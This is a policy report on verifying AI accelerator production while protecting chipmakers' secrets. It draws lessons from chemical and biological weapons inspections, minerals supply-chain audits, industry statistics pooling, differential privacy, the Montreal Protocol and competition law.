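Other protections apply at the plant. A facility agreement between the government and the OPCW sets the rules for inspecting one site. Schedule 2 plants must have one unless both sides waive it, and other commercial plants can ask for one. Governments can reject individual inspectors in advance. Companies can use managed access, much as nuclear plants do. The treaty also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects, declared or not, but no member is known to have done so.

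Samples can reveal a chemical company's recipe. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors should analyse them on site where possible, and the company can keep duplicates. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it added a condition that no sample may go to a laboratory outside the country. Kathleen Bailey, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had warned senators that traces of a sample stay in the analysis equipment even after thorough cleaning. To be safe, a company would have to buy and keep the contaminated parts, at about $15,000 per inspection. Bailey added that a spy could collect a sample by wiping a surface with a handkerchief. An inspector could take yield figures even more easily, by memorising them.

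If information leaks, a member state can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission, a 20-person panel that doesn't appear to have heard a case. A company has to rely on its government to bring one, and the treaty's confidentiality annex says that the OPCW isn't liable for leaks by its staff. American law partly fills this gap by letting companies sue the US government for harm that inspectors cause. TSMC would presumably want a similar guarantee, but it isn't obvious which government would give it one.

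### Have the protections worked?

The first American companies to receive inspectors were satisfied. At a hearing in September 2000, Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, described visits to seven of them (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). All seven thought they had protected their secrets by covering equipment and screening documents, and none reported bad publicity. Their costs ranged from about $6,000 to $107,000, though the companies calculated them differently. Susan Koch, a defence official, told the same hearing that 270 inspections and monitoring visits at military sites had led to no known disclosure of sensitive information.

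The seven companies had expected the loss of secrets to be the main problem, but none believed it had lost any. Seven is a small sample, though, and a company may never learn what an inspector noticed.

The OPCW's best-known security failures were unrelated to industry. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car with hacking equipment beside the OPCW's headquarters to break into its wireless network. The OPCW was then examining the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England and an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. In 2019 somebody leaked internal documents about Douma, and investigators concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. There is no public evidence that either incident exposed a company's secrets. But an agency that held data on current yields and future orders for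 AI chips would attract commercial spies as well as political ones.

### Why the drug industry resisted

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspections to check whether its members comply. In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol that would require annual declarations from plants that could make such weapons, allow investigations of suspected violations, and send inspectors to declared plants even when nobody suspected a violation.

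Drug companies objected mainly to the visits. In August 2000 members of PhRMA and FAS set out their positions in a joint article, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues' *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*. Both groups accepted declarations and investigations. FAS thought the visits were essential, but PhRMA thought they weren't worth the risk to companies' secrets and reputations. Three trade associations called some of the visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" in a letter quoted in Brown's *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*. Seachrist reports that the industry also thought the visits were unlikely to catch anyone breaking the treaty.

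Drug makers worried that inspections could damage their reputations. A vaccine maker wrongly suspected of growing anthrax could lose customers even after inspectors cleared it. Roger Majak, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told the House hearing that false alarms were much more likely in biology than in chemistry because the equipment and microbes involved have many innocent uses.

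Majak also explained why biological secrets are harder to protect than chemical ones. Companies have published much of what they know about making chemicals, and the remaining secret is often a single catalyst or technique that they can keep from inspectors. In a biological plant, the secret may be the genes of a living organism. Someone who stole a few cells could grow more, so Majak ruled out taking samples.

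Counting bacteria doesn't work either, because they multiply so quickly. Brown, who directed treaty compliance at BIS, says an *E. coli* bacterium weighs about one picogram (a trillionth of a gram) and can divide every 15 minutes. At that rate, one bacterium could become about a gram of bacteria in ten hours. A modern plant can also sterilise its equipment within hours. Inspectors might therefore see valuable secrets and still miss a weapons programme.

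Trial visits gave this view some support. The US Defense Department tried one at a vaccine plant in 1995 and was struck by how hard such technology was to inspect. A later trial tested managed access at a government-owned site, which had to let visitors in but could protect commercial secrets. Brown reports that the visitors picked up only limited proprietary information. However, they grew more suspicious of areas they couldn't enter, even after the site had offered them other evidence, and it was almost impossible to show that no weapons work was taking place.

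Supporters of inspections had reasonable replies to the drug makers' objections. Klotz and colleagues agreed that managers at each site, rather than government officials, should decide what inspectors could see, because the managers knew which information was sensitive. Drug plants were also used to inspections by medicines regulators, although those regulators are usually from the company's own government or a friendly one, and a treaty's inspectors might come from a competitor's country. Supporters added that visits only had to make a government doubt that it could hide a weapons programme in a civilian plant, not prove anybody innocent.

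*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that over 50 of about 55 negotiating governments had backed the draft protocol as the basis for a final agreement by the morning of 25 July 2001. Later that day, the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making compliance easier to verify, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The Arms Control Association reports that he also said inspections would have "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" in suspect foreign plants.

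Commercial secrets were only part of the reason. The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence research and its export controls, which some other governments hoped to weaken. Those governments might have blocked the protocol even if the drug industry had supported it. Some people in the industry were willing to help. A few years later, more than a dozen of its senior scientists and managers planned trial inspections for the Washington think tank CSIS, which hoped drug companies could play the part chemical companies had played earlier.

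The talks have made slow progress since then. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda. By August 2026 the group had settled almost all its verification text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but this text only sets out what future discussions might cover. The group had five working days left. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could collapse without an agreement. The group was meeting in Geneva again on 7 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Even if it succeeds, routine inspections of drug plants are probably years away.

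### Where chipmaking falls

Managed access could protect a foundry's recipes but not its yield. A stolen chip, however, can't be used to grow more, as a stolen microbial strain can. The closest chemical precedent for disclosing yield is the exact tonnage that Schedule 2 plants report. Joe Biden, then a senator, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Schedule 2 reporting rules would cover fewer than 35 American sites, all handling chemicals with limited commercial uses. AI accelerators, by contrast, are the most valuable product that many of the companies involved make or sell.

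Inspections would be much more useful at a foundry than at a drug plant. Wafers spend months in a plant and dies don't multiply, so an inspector has time to find them and can count them reliably. A foundry therefore couldn't use the drug industry's best argument, that inspectors would take its secrets and find nothing. But inspections would have to be more intrusive than at most chemical plants, because somebody would need to retest failed dies and check that other wafers didn't contain undeclared accelerators.

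Drug companies stood to lose little trade if the biological protocol failed. A chip agreement could penalise non-members much more heavily than the chemical treaty does, because its members could refuse to sell them accelerators or chipmaking machines. But such penalties can also fall on places that aren't able to join. Taiwan can't join the chemical treaty because most governments don't recognise it as a state, so the treaty's trade restrictions on non-members apply to Taiwanese companies however well they behave. A chip agreement would need a way to include Taiwan before it penalised non-members.

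Chemical companies also wanted their competitors to share the burden of inspections. The ICCA, which represents chemical trade associations worldwide, was still asking for a level playing field in 2008. Chipmaking is so concentrated that TSMC would carry most of the burden even if Intel, Samsung and SMIC accepted the same inspections.

The chemical industry had nearly two decades to shape the treaty and test it in its own plants. Foundries haven't publicly done anything similar. A trial at one packaging plant, with an older product and inspectors from a friendly country, would be a fairly cheap way to find out which figures inspectors need.

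The United States already has some of the experience it would need to inspect foundries under its national export controls. BIS, which administers those controls, also prepares American chemical companies for OPCW inspections and accompanies the inspectors. Brock found that companies were very satisfied with this help. If BIS itself inspected a foundry, however, the foundry would need someone else to protect its secrets.

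## Could an independent auditor see the records and report only the result?

An independent auditor would read the chipmakers' records and tell the verifier only whether the accounts balance, without revealing the yield. Nuclear and chemical inspectors, by contrast, work for the organisation that judges whether a state has complied, so that organisation can learn whatever they see. The auditor would still learn the yield, so chipmakers and governments would both have to trust the auditor.

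### How the audit would work

There is no public record of a foundry going through an audit like this. If it followed the pattern of a financial audit, the steps might be:

1. The verifier and the firms agree on what counts as a working die, how many dies may go missing, and exactly what the auditor will report.
2. The foundry, the packager and the memory makers close their records for the quarter, so that nobody can alter them later.
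3. Auditors read the records at each firm, on computers that stay there.
4. They compare a random sample of records with the physical dies and retest some of the rejects. They also pick wafers on the production line and look for them in the records.
5. They compare what each firm shipped with what the next one received.
6. They send the verifier a pass, a fail or a limit on the discrepancy, such as "fewer than 2,000 dies missing".

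In the fourth step, auditors have to trace records to wafers and wafers to records, because starting only from the records would never lead them to a wafer that somebody had left out. If 2% of the wafers in a plant were missing from the records, tracing 114 random wafers would find at least one unrecorded wafer about nine times in ten.

The fifth step makes it hard to keep everything on the premises. In the invented example, the foundry made 420,000 good dies. If the 15,000 dies in storage are still there, it should have shipped 405,000, but the packager received 402,000. To discover that 3,000 dies are missing, somebody has to take either the foundry's shipment total or the packager's receipt total off the premises. Shipments are less sensitive than yields, so a foundry might let the auditor leave with the shipment total and nothing else.

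A careless report could still give away the yield. Suppose the auditor reports that 3,000 dies are missing, or 0.7% of output. The verifier can divide the first number by the second and get about 430,000 good dies, which is close to the true figure. Yes-or-no answers are also risky if the verifier can keep asking questions. Starting from a range of 360,000 to 480,000 good dies, seven questions about whether output was above a given number would narrow the range to fewer than 1,000. The firms would therefore want to settle the questions before the audit starts.

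If the auditor reports a fail, someone else will probably need to see more than the result. An export-control agency could open an investigation and demand the records. Under an international agreement, the foundry's government might say that the auditor had made a mistake, and other governments would have no figures to check that against. The agreement would have to specify in advance when a second auditor repeats the work and when the verifier may inspect the records itself.

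Chipmakers already show accountants a lot of their records. Deloitte audits TSMC's accounts, which include the value of its unfinished wafers. But financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and a discrepancy of 3,000 dies would probably be too small. At $440 each, those dies are worth about $1.3 million, which TSMC earns from 3-nanometre wafers in less than half an hour. The audit team would also need test engineers, because accountants can't tell a good die from a bad one.

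### What people have proposed

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) argues that neutral third-party verification authorities and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data could help overcome the industry's opacity. The abstract doesn't say who would appoint these authorities or what they would report. The paper is mainly about whether somebody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture, and it recommends the strongest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most harm.

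An integrity auditor has to see designs and process steps that a count doesn't require, so a foundry would have good reason to keep the two jobs separate, even if one organisation did both. *Limitations of auditability in production processes*, from the Warsaw research centre CEZAMAT, raises two doubts about integrity audits. The first is whether anyone would let outsiders watch a production line, and the second is how the outsiders could know that the masks they are shown are the ones the plant really uses. The second is less of a problem for an auditor who is counting, because the wafers on the line are themselves the evidence.

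OHGOOD, a proposal for an international non-profit register of AI chips and their owners, has more operational detail. Manufacturers would send the register an identifier for each new chip. Buyers would confirm each purchase, perhaps within seven days, and the register would check owners' identities and investigate large losses. Manufacturers might also pay a refundable deposit of, say, 5% of a chip's price, which later owners would get back over five years if they kept the register up to date. At $40,000 per chip, the deposits on the invented order of 210,000 accelerators would total $420 million, so owners would have a strong reason to report.

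But OHGOOD would start with finished chips, so it wouldn't find good dies that a foundry had logged as failures. Its register would also be public by default, although the proposal discusses restricting access to governments or approved organisations. A public register would reveal Nvidia's customers and roughly how many chips each had bought, so OHGOOD would be more a neutral record-keeper than a confidential auditor.

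The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal wants a permanent third-party oversight role in the export of American AI systems, which would serve national export controls. Its *Verifying The Stack* (2026) acknowledges the firm's interest in the idea. It leaves open the questions a foundry would ask first, about accreditation, conflicts of interest, liability and the risk that a few audit firms would dominate the work.

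### Nvidia's new outside auditor

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Nvidia has agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, but the audit will not cover chip production data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX have also signed the accord. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the auditor will assess whether companies' controls on their most advanced AI models are working against risks such as hacking and help with biological weapons.

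The December timetable didn't widen the auditor's job, which the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes as "to monitor model safety". Neither document mentions wafers, yields, chip sales or customers, and TSMC isn't a signatory. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Nvidia will at least have to work out how to show an outsider confidential material about its models, which might make a later production audit a little easier to negotiate.

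### How auditors check smelters

The electronics industry already uses confidential audits to check where its metals come from. Chips and circuit boards contain tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, and armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo make money from mining these metals. Electronics companies can't easily inspect every mine, so the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body with over 500 member companies, organises audits of smelters and refiners. Gabos (2026), in *The Responsible Minerals Initiative*, calls these plants the "pinch point" because they are the narrowest part of the supply chain. Advanced foundries and packagers hold the same position in the AI chip supply chain.

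A smelter that joins the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process signs a confidentiality agreement and pays for its own audit. Under the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMAP Tin and Tantalum Standard* (2017), it lists every delivery it received during the audit period, which is a year for a first audit. Auditors tour the plant, interview managers and compare a sample of the deliveries with papers such as customs records and mine licences. They also calculate how much metal should be left:

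**closing stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − estimated losses**

The answer may differ from the smelter's own stock count by up to 10% of all the metal it processed in the period. Smelters that use ore from conflict areas normally face an audit every year, while those in a lower-risk scheme can wait three years.

The public can see the smelter's name, its country, whether it passed, and a summary of the audit. RMI members also get countries of origin, grouped by risk. The rules for public reports treat prices and supplier relationships as confidential. A chip audit could divide information in much the same way. The auditor would give the verifier the foundry's name and result but withhold its yield and customer list.

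Smelters accept this because their customers insist. Nvidia, for example, expects its suppliers to buy from smelters that have passed or are going through the process. In 2025 the European Commission recognised the programme's standards for all four metals, the first it had accepted under its rules for importers, according to the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *Further information about RMAP conformance*. Nvidia has less power over TSMC than over a tin smelter because it can't get most of its chips elsewhere. So a government that controls access to customers or machines would have to insist instead.

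### What minerals audits miss

Many smelters stay out of the audit programme. Donaldson, an American maker of filters, identified 352 smelters and refiners in its supply chain for 2023. Of these, 225 had passed the audit, 7 were going through the process, 29 had failed to conform and 91 had never enrolled. Only 63% of Donaldson's suppliers answered its questions, so its supply chain may have included more smelters. This is one company's list, and an electronics company might do better. A chip programme would have far fewer plants to enrol, but one large foundry staying out would matter more than the 91 smelters do.

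The 10% margin would be too wide to be useful for chips. In the invented order, 10% of the good dies is 42,000, enough for 21,000 accelerators. Smelters need a margin because they estimate their furnace losses, whereas a foundry can count its dies exactly. The minerals standard specifically requires an explanation when a smelter has more metal than its records predict, presumably because undeclared ore may have come in. A chip auditor would worry more about a shortfall of dies.

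The audit tests whether a smelter has a working system for checking its suppliers. The standard states that the audit doesn't determine whether the metal is free of links to conflict. Smelters don't have to trace the origin of recycled metal, so a dishonest supplier has a reason to describe fresh ore as scrap. Auditors check the paperwork and may look at the material's composition, but the incentive remains. A foundry has a similar incentive to log good dies as failures, and a chip audit that tested only whether the foundry had a good record-keeping system wouldn't check whether it had done so.

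The auditors also depend on information from further up the supply chain. Smelters may rely partly on other organisations to check mines and traders. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that one of these organisations, the ore-tagging scheme ITSCI, had tagged minerals from mines outside the scheme, including some mines where militias or child labour were present. ITSCI rejected the findings. In 2024 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that US disclosure rules had encouraged companies to track their minerals but that smuggling still made this difficult, especially for gold.

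Of the buyers that looked further into where their minerals came from in 2022, 53% couldn't find out, according to figures in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. This is only indirect evidence about the smelter audits, since these buyers use many sources and some of their smelters had never been audited. Better evidence on the auditors' accuracy has been hard to find. The law that created the disclosure rules told the Commerce Department to assess the separate private audits that companies file with their reports, but in 2016 the GAO found that Congress still lacked information about how accurate those audits were.

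Auditors at a foundry would have the advantage of being where the dies are made, but smuggling would happen further down the supply chain. In December 2025 US authorities shut down a network that had used false shipping papers and shell companies to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia accelerators to China, as nacicankaya recounts. TSMC's production records could have been accurate throughout. To enforce export controls, auditors would have to follow the chips to distributors and data centres, and many more firms would have to share their records.

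### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

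The minerals programme has adopted some of these safeguards. The smelter pays for the audit, but the programme approves auditors, reviews their performance and sends people to shadow some audits. Each audit then goes through three rounds of quality review before the smelter gets its result. A chip programme could go further by collecting a fee on every wafer and assigning auditors from a list. A foundry could reject an auditor with a conflict of interest, but it shouldn't know who the replacement would be.

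The auditor would need to be independent of the foundry's rivals, customers and investors as well as the foundry itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for safety audits at AI companies, makes genuine independence and careful management of conflicts of interest a core principle. A large audit firm may also advise the foundry's rivals, prepare Nvidia's tax returns or trade on behalf of investors. A firm that worked only for the programme would avoid most of these conflicts, but keeping enough chip engineers on its payroll between audits would be expensive.

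Those engineers would also be attractive recruits for Intel or Samsung. An auditor would already know some secrets, whereas the engineer at the centre of the TSMC leak had to ask old colleagues for them. A programme could ban auditors from working for chip companies for a year or two, after which most yield figures for a new process are out of date. Taiwanese law limits such bans on employees to two years and requires the former employer to pay compensation. California, where many chip designers are based, does not enforce most such bans. A programme could instead employ people near the end of their careers, though there may not be enough of them.

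A foundry could sue the audit firm for a leak, but it would have to show where the leak came from and what it cost. Packagers, customers and the foundry's own staff may also know the leaked figure, so the source could be hard to prove. A fixed penalty for each breach of the handling rules, such as photographing a screen, would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to prove a loss. The programme would also need a penalty for wrongly passing a foundry, because an auditor who feared only leaks would have a reason to look at as little as possible.

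### One auditor, a joint team or one for each stage

A single auditor is the simplest arrangement, but also the most dangerous if that auditor is dishonest. If different parties each appoint members to a joint team, the team is harder to corrupt because its members watch one another. Alternatively, separate auditors could check the foundry, the packager and the memory makers, and compare only the shipments between those companies.

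| Arrangement | Who learns the yield | What a dishonest auditor could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | One organisation | Pass a cheating firm and leak data from every stage | Everyone depends on the same organisation |
| Joint team | Every member at the foundry | Leak data, but not pass a cheat without the others | More people who could leak |
| One auditor per stage | The foundry's auditor | Leak data from one stage or falsify its count | Nobody sees the whole chain |

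Suppose, for illustration, that each auditor has a 5% chance of leaking and a separate 5% chance of taking a bribe. Adding a second auditor raises the chance of a leak from 5% to almost 10%, but the chance that both take a bribe is only 0.25%. If each of three stages has its own auditor, the chance of at least one leak is about 14%, though each leak would reveal less.

Separate auditors don't help much at wafer test, where a foundry can hide good dies among the rejects. Only the foundry's auditor would see the rejects, so bribing that one person could be enough to hide the dies, unless the memory count exposed it. A joint team at the foundry and single auditors elsewhere would make sense. For national export controls, one firm per stage may be enough, because BIS could refer a bribed auditor to the US Department of Justice for prosecution.

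### An auditor for both Washington and Beijing

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers a trusted third party that would inspect sensitive facilities and share only high-level findings. It calls this ideal, but judges that a body all the major powers would trust is "extremely difficult" to find or create. It instead proposes tamper-resistant hardware on AI chips. That hardware wouldn't help with dies that never become declared chips.

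The United States and China have settled a similar dispute over financial audits. For more than a decade, China kept American regulators from fully inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from American stock exchanges if the inspections remained blocked. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading audit files. That December the US audit regulator said it had received complete access.

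This is encouraging, but the files covered company accounts, and the Chinese companies wanted to keep their American investors. SMIC is already under US sanctions, so Washington would have less to threaten it with and might have to offer something instead. The inspection also went only one way, whereas a chip agreement would need China to trust audits of TSMC and the United States to trust audits of SMIC.

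A firm from a neutral country might satisfy both governments in principle, but it would need people who understand leading-edge chip testing, and most of them have worked for companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan, Europe or China. The firm could also lose any American clients if the US government disliked its findings. Training new auditors would be difficult too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that developing hardware verification can require deep knowledge of existing technology, which states may not want to share with rivals.

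A joint team looks more realistic, and rivals have used one before. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a shared agency since the early 1990s. But Taiwan would almost certainly refuse to let auditors from Beijing into TSMC. Both sides might accept engineers from other countries whom each government had approved by name. The engineers would need to start early, because Scher and Thiergart list tracking the chip supply chain among the measures that require substantial work before an agreement takes effect.

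## Would reporting only totals protect the firms?

A verifier could ask someone to add up the figures from several firms and release only the sum, instead of asking an auditor for a verdict on each firm. Statistical offices routinely publish business data this way, and chip companies have pooled some of their own figures for decades. A total protects a company well if many others of similar size contribute to it, but few companies that make AI chips have many peers of their size.

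### How a total gives away its parts

Suppose customers A, B and C buy 60, 30 and 10 units of a chip, and the foundry publishes the total of 100. B subtracts its own 30 and learns that A bought at most 70, which is within 17% of the actual number. If C hadn't bought any, B could have calculated A's purchase exactly.

Statistical offices have rules for spotting totals like this. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting published statistics, recommends the p% rule, under which an office withholds a total if:

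**total − largest contribution − second largest < p% of the largest**

At p = 20, the office suppresses the total because C's 10 units are less than 20% of A's 60, which is 12. The rule is based on B's estimate of A's figure because the second-largest contributor can always make the closest estimate of the largest. Some offices only require at least three contributors, a test that A, B and C would pass.

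Here is the p% rule applied to some invented shares:

| Contributors | Shares | Beyond the two largest | 20% of the largest | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three customers | 60, 30, 10 | 10 | 12 | No |
| Three memory makers | 50, 30, 20 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Two foundries | 95, 5 | 0 | 19 | No |

A total for high-bandwidth memory might therefore be safe, depending on how evenly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the market. A total for advanced logic dies would not be safe, because TSMC makes almost all of them. Even if fifty tiny foundries shared the last 5%, the total would still be a close estimate of TSMC's output. Adding up TSMC's sales to all its customers hides what each customer bought but still reveals TSMC's total sales.

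Two totals can reveal more than either does alone. If a verifier published both the wafers finished and the good dies made, anyone who knew the size of the dies could calculate the average yield. Suppose TSMC processed 95% of the wafers at a yield of 70%, and a rival processed the rest at 40%. The average would be 68.5%, so the rival would know TSMC's yield to within two percentage points even before subtracting its own production.

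Offices also have to prevent readers from working out a hidden figure by subtraction. In an example from sdcTools, an office hides the production of one part of an industry but publishes €56,600 million for the whole industry and €47,600 million and €8,002 million for the other two parts. Subtraction gives €998 million for the hidden part, so the office has to hide a second figure as well. Companies' own announcements can cause the same problem. When Nvidia's chief executive discloses how many accelerators the company has shipped, anyone with a total for the industry can work out its rivals' combined shipments.

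A company that notices such a leak may refuse to answer the next survey or, if it has to answer, send in false figures, which would be worse for a verifier.

### Ranges, delay and noise

Reporting a range makes the subtraction less precise. If the foundry reported "80 to 120" instead of 100, B would know only that A had bought at most 90, which is 50% more than it really did. As with the chemical industry's declarations, the verifier can't see changes within the range, but this doesn't matter if the edge of the range is the limit it is checking. "Below 250,000" is a very wide range, but it is enough to check a cap of 250,000, provided the verifier has some reason to believe the answer.

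Publishing totals late makes any confidential figures worked out from them less valuable, though no harder to work out. The verifier could receive figures promptly and publish them a year later. It would still have to choose the periods carefully. Someone with a total for January to June and another for January to July can subtract one from the other to get July's sales, which may all have gone to one customer.

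The third method is to add a random number to the total before releasing it. Differential privacy measures how much protection this noise gives. It requires that any published result be almost as likely with a particular entry in the data as without it. A parameter, usually written ε, sets how close the two probabilities must be. At ε = 1, including the entry can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

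A common choice is Laplace noise, which is usually close to zero but occasionally large. To hide one order of 10,000 chips at ε = 1, its standard deviation has to be:

**√2 × 10,000 ÷ 1 ≈ 14,100 chips**

The noise that hides a customer's order of 10,000 chips would also hide a diversion of 10,000 chips. Suppose the verifier compares the noisy production total with an exact count of chips in data centres, and accepts a false alarm one time in 20. It can raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds about 23,000 chips, so it would detect a diversion of 10,000 only about 14% of the time. Reducing the noise would make the diversion easier to detect, but it would also make the customer's order easier to detect, because both change the total by 10,000.

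Regular reporting makes this worse. If a customer orders 10,000 chips every quarter, an outsider can average the reports to cancel out some of the noise. To keep ε at 1 for the whole year, each quarterly report would need noise with a standard deviation of about 56,600 chips. Somebody also has to add the noise honestly, since a foundry that chose its own random numbers could choose ones that suited it.

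Noise matters much less for large totals. If a country had five million accelerators, an error of 14,100 would be about 0.3%.

### How chip companies have pooled their figures

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation whose members are chip companies, has collected sales figures for more than 35 years. Members report revenue and units sold, usually monthly, and receive the totals within four weeks of the month's end, according to WSTS's *Semiconductor market insights* (2024). WSTS divides the market into more than 150 products and four regions, and adds estimates for companies that don't take part.

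Under WSTS's *General Principles*, members send their figures to three outside firms with accountants' qualifications, which combine them before WSTS receives them. According to WSTS's *Partners*, these firms check that the entries are complete, consistent and plausible, and ask members about anything odd. They don't physically count the chips. These checks are good enough for market research, where members have little reason to lie, but a company could hide accelerators by sending in plausible numbers.

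WSTS has changed its categories when they revealed too much about individual firms. In 2004 it merged programmable logic chips with another group because two companies, Xilinx and Altera, held more than 90% of that market, according to EE Times' *SIA committed to data programs, says chief*. Microprocessors had the same problem. AMD left WSTS in late 2011 and Intel followed in early 2012. Together they had about 90% of the market, and Intel alone had more than 80%, so each could have estimated the other's sales closely from the total.

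Both companies said only that membership no longer suited them, though most people in the industry assumed their market shares were the reason. In EE Times' *Intel, AMD pull out of WSTS*, the analyst Bill McClean predicted that the microprocessor data would be "pure guessing" without them.

In March 2026, WSTS's *Member Companies* listed 49 companies, including all three makers of high-bandwidth memory, so WSTS might be able to total memory stacks without recruiting new members. But Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Broadcom weren't on the list, so WSTS would have to guess the largest sellers' sales to total AI accelerators. TSMC appears to be ineligible because, according to WSTS's *Membership*, members must design chips and sell them under their own names.

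Foundries once took part in a programme much closer to what a verifier would want. Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS) began in 1994 with support from trade associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Every quarter, its members reported how many wafers a week they could process and how many they had started, divided into eight groups by the size of the features on the chip. Membership was voluntary and open to any chipmaker, and the programme had 27 members in August 2009, according to SICAS (2009).

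Outside firms collected the data, and SICAS published only world totals. Even its members couldn't see anything more detailed. For the second quarter of 2009, it reported a capacity of 2.1 million wafers a week, of which chipmakers were using 76.7%. It also gave a separate figure for foundry wafers, 288,300 a week, although few large foundries existed.

In 2011 the two large Taiwanese foundries, TSMC and UMC, stopped contributing to SICAS, as did the memory maker Nanya. TSMC said it regarded detailed capacity figures, such as those for each process generation, as trade secrets, but it continued to publish its overall capacity. UMC told EE Times (*SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report*, 2012) that it left because it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry in the survey, leaving "a data pool of one". UMC was presumably referring to the separate figure for foundries, since SICAS published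 nothing by country.

SICAS covered 88% of the world's capacity in the 1990s. Its coverage fell from 70% to 57% when the Taiwanese companies left, and its executive committee closed the programme in early 2012. Nearly three years later, Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (2014) still identified no reliable replacement.

TSMC objected to giving its capacity by process generation even though outsiders would see only a world total. This is probably the best evidence of what foundries think of reporting only totals, and it isn't encouraging. TSMC's departure from the voluntary programme also left UMC more exposed. Such a programme can collapse this way because each company that leaves weakens the protection for the others. A legal duty to report would prevent that, but TSMC would still dominate the total.

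Pooling works better among suppliers with many competitors. SEMI, a trade association for companies that supply chipmakers, runs pooling programmes, most of which cover more than 80% of their markets. It doesn't track the market shares of individual suppliers.

### How the ozone treaty treats a country with one producer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 7, quoted in a report by the Ozone Secretariat (1991), requires each government to report its country's production, imports and exports of these chemicals. If a country has only one producer, the national production total is also that company's output.

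The treaty reduces the exposure partly by limiting a weighted total for each group of chemicals. Each chemical's weight reflects how much harm a tonne of it does to ozone. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so 1,000 tonnes of the first and 500 tonnes of the second give a total of 1,400. A reader who sees only that total can't tell how much of each chemical the company made.

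For many purposes the treaty also uses a country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 10,000 tonnes, imports 1,000 and exports 4,000 has a consumption of 7,000. Readers can't work out its production from that figure unless the trade figures are also public.

Governments can also mark their data as confidential. A 1989 decision by the treaty's members then requires the secretariat to combine figures from several countries before publishing them. Other governments can apply to see the confidential data if they promise in writing to keep it secret. Similar rules for chips would give a country's only foundry much the same protection from its competitors, but not from a rival government, which could apply to see the data.

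A chip agreement could easily copy the weighting by counting computing power instead of chips. Combining countries' totals wouldn't help much, because a joint total for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would still be mostly TSMC's output.

The ozone treaty's reported totals could also be checked independently against air measurements, and chips have no equivalent check. In 2018 scientists reported from such measurements that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, although governments' official totals showed almost no production since 2010.

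### When rivals may share figures

Even if the companies agreed to pool their data, competition law might limit what they could do with it. Companies that know one another's current output and future plans can hold back supply together and raise prices. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory chip prices in the United States, and Micron avoided charges by cooperating with the investigation.

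Reporting to a government carries less risk, because the companies aren't giving the figures to one another. The risk increases when the government or an industry body sends totals back to them. WSTS's *Information Management* bars members from discussing future prices, inventories or the balance of supply and demand at its meetings.

American companies used to have a fairly clear test. In 1993 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued statements on health care that other industries also came to rely on. The agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of prices or costs if it met these conditions:

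- A third party ran the survey.
- The data was more than three months old.
- Each published figure drew on at least five companies, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it, and readers couldn't identify any company's data.

The Department of Justice withdrew these statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed that July. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 they asked the public for ideas on a replacement, according to DLA Piper (2026). They were still working on it in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked lawyers in *The Prompt* (2026) what the replacement should cover.

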